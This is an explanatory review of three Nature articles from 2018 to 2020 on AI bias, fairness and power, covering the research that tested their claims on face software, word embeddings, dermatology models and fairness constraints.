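# Three Nature articles on AI bias, fairness and power, 2018 to 2020

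## The three articles and the terms they use

Between July 2018 and November 2020, Nature published three articles about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do to the people it sorts, labels and identifies. Most of this AI is machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The first article, by two Stanford professors, urged computer scientists to repair biased data and algorithms. Two years later, a columnist asked readers to look instead at who gains power from AI, and that autumn a news feature covered facial-recognition research that some scientists thought nobody should be doing. These are separate problems, since software can work equally well on everybody's face and still serve mainly the police force that bought it, and a laboratory can build such software from photographs of people who never agreed to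 take part.

### The articles

*AI can be sexist and racist* (Zou and Schiebinger, 2018) appeared in Nature's Comment section in the issue of 19 July 2018 (volume 559, pages 324 to 326), with a milder headline in print, "Design AI so that it's fair". James Zou was an assistant professor of biomedical data science at Stanford University in California. Londa Schiebinger, a professor of the history of science there, directed Gendered Innovations, a project on gender in science, medicine and engineering. They asked whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others, and whether the fault lies in its training data or in how it learned from them. They called on computer scientists to find the sources of bias, correct the data and write algorithms that are robust to skewed data.

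Pratyusha Ria Kalluri's *Don't ask if AI is good or fair, ask how it shifts power* (2020) is a one-page column in World View, a section subtitled "A personal take on science and society". It appeared online on 7 July 2020 and in print two days later, on page 169 of volume 583. Kalluri is a computer scientist, and was in Stanford's Computer Science Department when she, William Agnew and colleagues published *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), a study of computer-vision papers and the patents that cite them. In the 2020 column, she asks whom an AI system makes stronger and whom it makes weaker. The summary line reads, "Those who could be exploited by AI should be shaping its projects." In her headline, she rejects the kind of question Zou and Schiebinger had asked in their 2018 Comment, though she may not have had that article in mind.

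The news feature, "The ethical questions that haunt facial-recognition research", by Nature journalist Richard Van Noorden, came out on 18 November 2020. It accompanied a survey of 480 researchers, all of whom, according to the notes for Nature's podcast *The troubling rise of facial recognition technology*, had published papers on facial recognition, AI or computer science. The podcast's presenters put the central question as "Can this sort of work be justified?" A project can be unjustified because of its purpose or because of how researchers obtain their pictures of faces.

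The account here is based on the full text of the Comment, and on library records, independent coverage and related papers for the column and the feature. Coverage of the feature includes reports by two trade news sites, Biometric Update (*Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say in ethics survey*) and ID Tech Wire. It also includes a notice from KIM HfG Karlsruhe, a group at a German university of art and design, whose research fellow Adam Harvey appears in the feature.

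### What the formats can establish

None of the three articles is a peer-reviewed research paper, which is a report of new work that a journal accepts after outside specialists have checked its methods and claims. Nature's guide for contributors, *Other submitted material*, which was online in 2009, lists commentaries and news features among the journal's "informal material". Under that guide, an editor commissions every commentary and looks for expert opinion that is "often provocative". If the practice still held in 2018, Nature invited Zou and Schiebinger to write for their expertise on the subject. That is a reason to take their judgement seriously, though as expert opinion rather than a research finding.

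A reader can trace the facts in a Comment through its references. This one has ten. Two are preprints, which are papers posted before any journal has reviewed them, and three are works that Zou or Schiebinger wrote or edited, so the pair were arguing partly from their own findings. Each factual claim is as strong as the work it cites. Other sentences have no study behind them. For example, Zou and Schiebinger write that retraining face software on a more balanced set of images "should improve" its accuracy, which is a prediction that an experiment would have to test.

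Kalluri's column is one page long, which leaves room for little beyond an argument. Much of that argument is about who ought to have a say in AI. Measurement cannot settle that question, so readers have to weigh her reasons. The argument also relies on factual claims, for instance that AI research helps some institutions watch other people. These claims can be tested, and her later study with colleagues tests one of them.

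Features are journalism. Maher (2024), in *Nature Pitch Guidelines*, describes them as long-form pieces, typically 1,600 to 3,200 words, for an audience of mainly working scientists, and often with "a strong narrative and vivid characters". A reporter can establish that a laboratory released a set of photographs, that a critic objected and that a publisher responded. But reporters choose cases partly for the story they make, so a feature is weak evidence of how common such cases are. The survey helps here, because Nature asked several hundred people the same questions and counted the answers. It still records opinions, and a majority of researchers can be wrong about what is ethical. How well it represents the field depends on whom Nature asked and who replied.

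### Training data, word embeddings and data subjects

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. For a program that names the objects in photographs, each example is a picture with a label such as "bride" or "dog". During training, the program predicts a label, compares it with the one supplied and adjusts its internal numbers to make fewer errors. Many researchers have used ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, for this purpose. Researchers usually assemble such collections by copying material from websites in bulk, then have students or paid online workers write the labels. People therefore choose which sites to search, which words to search for and which labels to offer, and the resulting collection is the model's only source of information about the world.

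A word embedding is a representation of each word as a list of numbers, so that words used alike lie close together. Mathematicians call such a list a vector, and it fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Training on a large body of text moves the points about until words that keep similar company, such as "doctor" and "physician", are neighbours. Directions in the space come to carry meaning too. If v(king) stands for the vector of the word "king", then in a good embedding

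v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen)

so a program can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to ..." by arithmetic. Nobody has told the program what a king is. It has only the patterns in the text, and where writers have habitually put women together with some occupations and men with others, the distances between the points preserve the habit.

A data subject is a person whom data describe or whom a system makes decisions about. The term is useful because this person is often not the one who buys or runs the software. When an employer uses software to judge the faces of job applicants on video, the employer is the customer and each applicant is a data subject. Someone whose holiday photograph ends up in a training collection is also a data subject, and may never find out. Discussions of research ethics usually connect the term with informed consent, which a person gives when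 they agree to the use of data knowing beforehand what others will do with it. Biometric Update uses both terms in its report on the survey.

### Facial recognition and facial analysis

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for readers without technical training, sorts face software by the question it answers: whether there is a face in the image, what kind of face it is, or whose face it is. Face detection, the first kind, only finds and locates faces, and the other kinds often depend on it. Facial analysis, the second, infers a trait, such as gender or ethnicity, from a face. Facial recognition, the third, matches a face to an identity.

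Facial recognition takes two forms. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner, while identification compares a face with many others.

**Example: a camera at an office door**

A company that wants a door to open only for its staff can photograph every employee and use software to convert each photograph into a digital representation of the face. Engineers call this set of representations the gallery. When somebody walks up to the door, the software finds the face in the camera's picture, computes the same kind of representation and compares it with each one in the gallery. If one is similar enough, the software reports a match and the door opens. If the visitor does not work there, the software should report no match.

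This is identification. If software at the same door guessed the visitor's age or mood instead, it would be doing facial analysis, which needs no gallery because it doesn't look up a name.

Facial recognition and facial analysis go wrong in different ways. A recognition system can mistake two people for the same person, which is serious if one of them is a suspect, or fail to match two pictures of the same person. With facial analysis, it is also uncertain whether the trait can be seen in a face at all. Buolamwini and colleagues point out that many products sold as "emotion recognition" actually classify expressions. They can detect a smile, but the person smiling may not be happy.

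Writers often blur the distinction. The primer itself groups all these tools under "facial recognition technologies", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, treats face analysis as another form of face recognition. In 2018 Zou and Schiebinger wrote of "commercial facial recognition systems" that misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, although guessing gender is facial analysis. This matters when people cite such results in arguments about policing, because an error rate for gender does not measure how often the same company's software would attach the wrong name to a face. It would be fair to suspect that a developer had neglected darker-skinned people in both products, but confirming this would take a separate test.

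### The setting, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Zou and Schiebinger complained that, in computer science, universities and companies gave credit for ever more sophisticated algorithms but paid relatively little attention to how the data were collected. By the middle of 2020 facial recognition software had become part of a public dispute about the police in the United States. On 25 May a white police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, by pinning him to the ground. ITPro's *Amazon halts police use of its facial recognition tech* describes two weeks of intense protest against police brutality before the first large companies changed their policies.

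Three did so within four days. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, reported that IBM had told members of Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose software for facial recognition or analysis. On 10 June, Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition software for one year. Amazon kept it available to organisations that search for missing children and victims of trafficking, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. Microsoft followed on 11 June, according to *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which was campaigning for a ban on face surveillance.

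The three companies committed to different things. IBM gave up a line of products, while Amazon suspended police use of its technology for a year. Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law on the subject "grounded in human rights", but Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology*, noted that it was not selling to them at the time. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that if every responsible company left the market, less scrupulous ones would take it over. Matt Cagle, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), replied that Microsoft was meanwhile supporting state legislation that would legitimize and expand police use. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely on 18 May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021).

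Vanian reported critics' complaints that this software made more mistakes with women and people of colour, and that police departments with a history of racial discrimination could misuse it. Microsoft had been working to reduce the mistakes, but better accuracy would not prevent misuse and might make the software more attractive to a department that wanted to monitor a neighbourhood. IBM's letter to Congress was chiefly about misuse and referred to mass surveillance and racial profiling. Kalluri's column appeared less than four weeks after Microsoft's announcement, when the question of who holds such tools was already in the news.

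The companies' promises concerned their products, and academic research on facial recognition continued. In November, Nature published a series of features on the subject and an editorial, *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning* (2020), which called on researchers, funders and institutions to respond. According to the editorial, many people in the field were worried because they knew their work made it possible to identify people, and so to target them, on an unprecedented scale. Some had joined campaigners who wanted governments to suspend use of the technology while lawmakers reconsidered where and how it should be used.

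## Tests of datasets and models: Zou and Schiebinger on bias

Zou and Schiebinger's Comment describes skewed training data, the way programs learn from them, and a feedback loop in which a biased system makes the next set of data worse. Researchers have since tested several of the article's examples and remedies, and Zou took part in one of these tests.

### How bias gets in

Zou and Schiebinger's main evidence about data concerns ImageNet. More than 45% of its images come from the United States, which has 4% of the world's population, while China and India together supply 3% of the images and have 36% of the population. Zou and Schiebinger think this partly explains why vision software labelled a photograph of an American bride in white "bride" and "wedding", but one of a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". They are sensible to say "partly", because neither the image counts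 nor the mislabelled photograph shows how much of the mistake would disappear if ImageNet had more Indian pictures.

Medical images cost more to collect and label, so medical datasets can be less representative. In 2017 researchers trained a model on 129,450 images to recognise skin cancer. According to the Comment, fewer than 5% of the images showed dark skin, and nobody tested the model on dark-skinned people.

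Training can make such an imbalance worse, because a typical program maximizes overall accuracy. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pictures, 950 from patients in group A and 50 from group B. One model is right about 90% of group A and 60% of group B, giving 855 + 30 = 885 correct answers, or 88.5%. Another is right about 88% of both groups, giving 836 + 44 = 880, or 88%. The program will keep the first model, although it is wrong about 40% of group B, compared with 12% for the second. At these accuracy rates, the program would choose the second model if group B made up more than about 6.7% of the pictures instead of 5%. The usual check would not reveal the problem, because developers tend to test a model on a random portion of the same collection, where group B is just as rare.

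Zou and Schiebinger describe a feedback loop that begins once a system is in use. Google Translate often turned Spanish phrases about women into "he said", which they attribute to English text, where masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by two to one, down from four to one in the 1960s. Every "he said" that reaches a website may become training text for a later system, and they feared that this could undo part of the change. The loop is plausible, but they don't measure its effect or estimate how much of the web is machine translation.

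### The remedies and what they require

A datasheet is a standard document stating how people collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is for. Zou and Schiebinger wanted every training set to come with this information, including statistics on geography, gender and ethnicity and the exact instructions given to paid labellers. They asked machine-learning conferences to require it from authors. If somebody at the invented hospital read a datasheet for its pictures, they would learn that only 5% come from group B, but the datasheet would not add any pictures.

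Adding pictures from group B is the more direct fix, but it is expensive in medicine and requires deciding which groups to balance. Zou and Schiebinger warn that convenient divisions such as "woman/man" and "black/white" miss much of the complexity of gender and ethnicity.

A fairness constraint is a condition, added to training or decisions, that requires a chosen measure to be equal or similar across groups or individuals. The hospital could require that

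|accuracy on A − accuracy on B| ≤ 0.05

which excludes the first model, with its gap of 0.30, and allows the second. It would also allow a model that is right about 60% of both groups, so a constraint of this kind needs a goal for accuracy beside it.

Developers can also change the learning method so that the model depends less on sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity, gender or income, and on anything correlated with them. Leaving the attribute out of the data may achieve little. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, describes evidence that a model's internal features can encode demographic information that nobody supplied. Removing everything correlated with ethnicity is more thorough, but may remove information a doctor needs.

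Zou and Schiebinger called these methods promising but in need of refinement and real-world trials. They also pointed out that someone must record people's groups accurately before a developer can constrain or correct anything, and that the developer must choose in advance which biases to avoid. For example, a hospital that has never recorded who belongs to group B cannot calculate the gap.

Zou and Schiebinger's last proposal was the AI audit, in which an algorithm would systematically test a model or dataset for bias. An audit can find problems that its designers thought to look for, but fixing them is a separate job. Their example came from word embeddings.

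### The doctor and the nurse

Zou and Schiebinger report that an algorithm used to test a word embedding found that "man" is to "doctor" as "woman" is to "nurse". The underlying study is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which Zou co-authored. The researchers generated 150 analogies for the pair "she" and "he" from an embedding trained on Google News, and showed each one to ten US crowd workers. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the analogies, and at least five thought 72 of them appropriate.

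To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the most common method gives every word x in the vocabulary a score:

score(x) = cos(x, doctor) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The word with the highest score is the answer. "Doctor" gets the maximum of 1 in the first term because it is compared with itself, but standard programs skip words already in the question.

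Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that this makes "doctor" an impossible answer. When they changed the code to allow every word, the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to x" changed from "nurse" to "doctor", and the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". With the Comment's wording, "man" and "woman", the standard program returned "gynecologist" rather than "nurse", and without the restriction it returned "doctor". Bolukbasi and colleagues scored pairs of words with a different formula, but in practice it also gives a word paired with itself a score of zero.

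When Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction, accuracy on a standard set of analogy questions fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program repeated a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Forcing a new word is useful when the right answer is "queen", but misleading when the fair answer is the same word again. Nissim and colleagues name the Comment among the popular articles that spread such misleading examples to readers who had no means of checking them.

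A fairer test question includes the unbiased answer as an option. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses one prompt in which a man and a woman have each performed surgery. The language model must choose whether the man is less likely, equally likely or more likely than the woman to be a doctor.

Nissim and colleagues nevertheless agree that word embeddings encode bias, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had evidence of it that did not depend on analogies. They measured how far the vector for each occupation leaned towards "she" or "he", and the result correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupation was (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

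They also tried to remove the bias. From ten pairs such as "she" and "he", they calculated a gender direction g of length 1. For each word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part of its vector w that lay along g,

w′ = w − (w · g)g

and then rescaled the result to length 1. A further step placed every neutral word at an equal distance from both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Afterwards, crowd workers saw stereotypes in 6% of the top 150 analogies, down from 19%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

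Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remained after debiasing. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and used a program to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 formerly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of them, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. Guessing would give 50%.

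The subtraction changes each vector in only one direction, so most words keep their old neighbours. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that sorts job applications could still learn to mark down applications that use words from this group. Gonen and Goldberg got similar results with a second method, which tries to isolate gender during training. Zou and Schiebinger are right that moving the vectors can reduce the bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured, but they are too optimistic about the patterns that a later program might use.

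### Commercial face software, tested twice

The Comment's figures for face software come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which found that the software misidentified the gender of 35% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The photographs were balanced by skin type, which a dermatologist judged on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and not by ethnicity, as the Comment says.

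The Comment's two figures come from different products. In *Gender Shades*, 34.7% is IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women, and 0.8% is Face++'s for lighter-skinned men. Mixing the products did not exaggerate the problem, since IBM's own rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3%. Microsoft's rates for the same two groups were 20.8% and 0.0%. Every mistake Microsoft's product made on the South African pictures, which were of consistent quality, was about a darker-skinned woman, so poor photographs from some parliaments do not explain the gap. The cause may still be something correlated with skin colour, such as hairstyles or face shapes that were rare in the companies' training data.

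Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall errors also fell, so these companies narrowed the gap without giving up accuracy.

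Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's about 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. These results fit the idea that public criticism had pushed the other three companies to act, but they are not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

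The companies credited much of the improvement to better data, as Zou and Schiebinger would have expected. But they did not publish their training sets, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of new data from that of new methods. IBM later built a more varied collection using photographs from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use. The improvement was also limited to guessing gender. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition algorithms, false matches in one-to-one checks were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Kalluri's objection also remains, because making a product accurate does not settle who will use it on whom.

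### Skin disease

Zou and Schiebinger wrote in their Comment that the 2017 skin-cancer model might perform very differently in different populations. Zou later helped to test this with Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), the team collected 440 photographs of skin lesions from 390 patients at Stanford clinics, with a laboratory diagnosis for every lesion. They matched the 208 photographs of the lightest skin types with the 207 of the darkest as closely as possible by diagnosis, age, gender and date.

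They ran three models on the pictures. One, DeepDerm, is based on the model that the Comment discussed. The table shows each model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Its own earlier test | All new pictures | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
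|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At the cut-off its developers would have used, DeepDerm caught 69% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. Each group had fewer than 50 cancers, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The table also shows that the models did badly on light skin, partly because some of the diseases were rare. When Daneshjou and colleagues left those diseases out, all three models improved, and ModelDerm's gap between skin types disappeared. The other two models still did worse on dark skin.

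The team then retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to make a model work well for every group. The gap remained, and the team concluded that the training data was at fault rather than the methods. That may be right, but the experiment did not fully test the methods because the training images had no record of skin tone. The team had to group the images by source and assume that skin tone varied between sources. Zou and Schiebinger had described this difficulty, in which a developer cannot protect a group that nobody has recorded.

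The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that Daneshjou and colleagues narrowed the gap by training models further on suitable images, but it concludes that demographic balance alone does not resolve bias. Another review, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined results from several studies and found that the average AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin.

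*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that skin tone may be a smaller part of the problem than unfamiliar diseases. It compared four models on an enlarged version of the Stanford collection, with 656 images, and on a second collection with many non-cancerous conditions, such as eczema. The measure was balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight however common it is. A model trained on skin cancer scored 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on the second collection. Across the four models, the gaps between skin types ranged from 0.10 to 0.18. The models did not all favor the same skin types, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

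These numbers warrant some caution because the skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group. It also involved only deciding whether a lesion was cancerous, while the disease test involved the harder task of choosing among seven categories. Still, a developer who balanced a collection by skin tone but left out eczema would probably build a poor tool for a clinic that mostly treats eczema.

Other areas of medicine have similar gaps. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* describes repeated findings that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups than in others, and that the differences are sometimes larger for Black women. The review also questions the Fitzpatrick scale, which was not designed as a general measure of skin tone. A datasheet that reports it may therefore still describe patients poorly.

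Conferences seem to value data more than they did in 2018. By 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had a Datasets and Benchmarks Track, and Kunwor and colleagues cite a collection of images of Indian skin disorders that appeared there. The track gives researchers credit for collecting data, credit that Zou and Schiebinger had found lacking. It falls short of their request that standard documentation be a condition of submitting any machine-learning paper.

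### When a fairness constraint does harm

*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular fairness constraints often hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Its main example uses health-survey data on 18,000 US adults to study screening for type 2 diabetes. Screening takes time and money, and earlier research suggested that it is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. At the same age and weight, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients have a higher risk than white patients.

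A model that ignores race therefore underestimates the risk for the first three groups and overestimates it for white patients. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, it estimates a risk of about 1.15%, which leads to a recommendation against screening, but the actual risk is close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one that was not worth the cost.

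Equal screening rates cause a similar problem. With the 1.5% threshold, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for white patients. Equalizing the share of people with diabetes who go unscreened has the same effect. At the 1.5% threshold, that share is 1.7% for white patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients. Making it 0.7% for both would mean turning away Asian patients who have a fairly high risk.

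This is a serious objection to two of the Comment's remedies, fairness constraints and reduced dependence on sensitive attributes. It applies where groups really differ in the outcome a model predicts. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that error rates are a useful check on face software, because there is no reason to expect gender to be harder to identify in people with darker skin.

They also give the arguments against using race. Some people think it is wrong to decide anything about a person on the basis of race, whatever the results. Others worry that a medical calculator with a box for race encourages the belief that races are biologically different, and that patients who already distrust the health system will trust it less. Someone with either view might leave race out even if that meant missing some diagnoses.

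Not everyone wants the best total result, either. In a small poll, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 people how an imaginary city should share out free rides to court. In this city, people who miss a hearing can be jailed, and rides for Black residents cost more because they live further away. Only 19% of respondents chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail (730), which gave 30% of the rides to Black residents. The most popular plan divided the rides equally and kept 710 people out of jail.

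## The argument about power and studies of research papers: Kalluri

People who answered that poll could decide how to divide the rides, but not whether the city should jail residents for missing a hearing. Kalluri's 2020 column is about who makes the larger decisions. She and her colleagues have since studied research papers and patents for evidence of whose interests AI research serves.

### The column's argument

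*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) says Kalluri's column argued that the core values of machine learning are close to those of the most privileged people, and described how models could instead move power from the most powerful to the least. An employer that took the column's summary line seriously would consult job applicants before buying software to judge them, and would drop the plan if their objections were good enough. Kalluri's *Highlighted talks* lists an earlier talk on the theme, "Thoughts on how machine learning shifts power", given at the NeurIPS conference in 2019.

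*Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) cites the column as an example of a radical approach to AI, one that tries to change the social order rather than preserve it. Zajko, a sociologist, argues that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. A government that watched everyone equally would not be biased, nor would a predatory lender that targeted everyone equally. Similarly, an employer can give equally qualified applicants the same chance without anybody asking why some groups have fewer qualifications.

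### When a fair rule widens inequality

Three months after the column appeared, Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, put a similar argument into mathematics. In their set-up, a decision-maker such as an employer either hires a person (W = 1) or does not (W = 0). M is the person's merit, which here means only what the employer cares about, such as the money the person would bring in, and c is the wage. The employer wants to maximize the average of

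W × (M − c)

but cannot observe M in advance. It therefore predicts M from what it knows about each applicant, and hires everyone whose predicted merit is above c.

Kasy and Abebe concentrate on a common definition of fairness called predictive parity, under which the people hired from each group have the same average merit:

E[M | W = 1, group 1] = E[M | W = 1, group 2]

Here E stands for an average, and the conditions after the bar say whom it covers.

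This example is adapted from one of theirs. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply to a company. In group 1, 80 would do the job well, and in group 2, 60 would. A good worker brings in $60,000 a year, a bad one brings in nothing, and the wage is $30,000. If the company knows only each applicant's group, it expects an average of $48,000 from group 1 and $36,000 from group 2, so it hires all 200. This is unfair by the definition above, because 80% of the workers from group 1 are good, compared with 60% of those from group 2.

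The company then buys a test that identifies good workers perfectly. It hires 80 people from group 1 and 60 from group 2, all of them good, so the rule is fair. But 60 people no longer have a job, 40 of them from group 2, and incomes are less equal between the groups and within each one. The company still brings in $8.4 million, but its wage bill has fallen from $6 million to $4.2 million, so its profit has risen from $2.4 million to $4.2 million. In practice, some of the 60 might find work that suits them better, in which case the test would do more good than these figures suggest.

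Kasy and Abebe identify three limits of fairness. First, any inequality justified by merit is considered fair, although the employer defines merit and nobody has to ask why fewer people in group 2 would do the job well. Second, fairness doesn't account for what happens outside the algorithm. If group 2 is already poorer and a government pays companies to hire from it, the subsidy can make hiring less fair and incomes more equal. Third, fairness is measured between groups, so it doesn't capture inequality within them. In one example, an employer meets a new fairness requirement by turning away the less productive half of one group. Nobody else gets a job as a result, and overall inequality rises.

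### Two other ways to judge an algorithm

Kasy and Abebe prefer to ask how an algorithm changes inequality or welfare in the whole population. This means comparing people's outcomes, such as income, with what those outcomes would have been under different decisions.

They tried this with data on COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They compared the actual scores, which run from 1 to 10, with two imaginary alternatives. In one, each Black defendant's score is one point lower and each white defendant's is one point higher. In the other, the scores predict reoffending perfectly. The table counts a defendant as flagged if the score is above 4. The spread is the range that covers the middle half of defendants.

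| Scores | Flagged defendants who reoffended (Black / white) | Average jail time in days (Black / white) | Spread of jail time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 |

The actual scores are fairer than the adjusted ones by predictive parity, but with the actual scores the gap in jail time between Black and white defendants is about 23 days instead of 12. Perfect prediction removes the remaining unfairness, leaves the gap in jail time almost unchanged and more than doubles the spread. These numbers are only illustrative, because they depend on the assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, differences in score are as good as random. In the slides *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) call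 this assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration".

The other approach is to ask who chooses the objective. In the hiring example, the company bought the test, decided what it should predict and kept the gains. Kasy and Abebe propose working backwards from an algorithm's decisions to the value they imply for each person's welfare. If a decision costs c and would benefit a person by an amount b, a rule designed to maximize social welfare selects that person only when

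ω × b > c

where ω is the weight that the rule gives to the person. Suppose that a job costs $30,000 to provide, and that it would be worth $20,000 to one applicant and $40,000 to another. An employer who hires the first and rejects the second is acting as if the first had a weight above 1.5 and the second a weight below 0.75.

These weights measure who benefits, although Kasy and Abebe treat them as one measure of social power. A company could give its applicants high weights and still allow them no say in the rule. Kalluri wants people to have that say, and the formula does not capture it.

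### Whether to keep measuring fairness

Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, a chapter for a 2026 book. Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation that runs it and the people it affects, so an algorithm alone is not the kind of thing that can be fair or unfair.

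One of his examples is a risk score that courts in Kentucky began to use when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties increased their leniency more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, a difference that testing the score alone could not have revealed. Within any one county, the two groups benefited about equally.

He also cites hiring software. Journalists found that one product gave a video interview a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf behind the applicant. Employers mostly use such tools for jobs like retail and call-centre work, so the indignity falls on people with low incomes. The software could still pass an AI audit if it treated men and women, or Black and white applicants, equally badly.

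Narayanan is particularly concerned with ensuring that people can get an explanation and appeal. In the Netherlands, the use of an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud led to a scandal that brought down the government. Equal error rates would not have given the accused a way to challenge the decision.

There is still a good case for fairness measures, and Narayanan makes part of it. Facebook changed its advertising system, Amazon abandoned a CV-screening program that was biased against women, and police in the UK revised a tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such changes. He thinks fairness measures are useful as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, but that algorithms should not be required to satisfy them.

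The measures are also practical. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only photographs and access to the products to show that face software was failing darker-skinned women, whereas Kasy and Abebe had to make an assumption they did not believe to estimate effects on jail time. Unequal results can expose an employer so prejudiced that it turns away people it would have profited from hiring. The measures are worth keeping for finding problems like these, as long as nobody takes a good result as proof that the system should exist.

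### What influential papers value

Kalluri's claim about the values of machine learning is partly empirical, and Birhane and colleagues looked for evidence by reading 100 papers. These were the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and ended with 59.

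Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any social need the work might meet, and only four made a rigorous case that it would meet one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, including papers on swapping faces and on identifying people in images.

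Two people independently labelled 40% of the papers. They agreed on values 87% of the time. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.45 for values, 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for possible harm. The findings about need and harm are therefore more reliable than the exact percentage for any one value.

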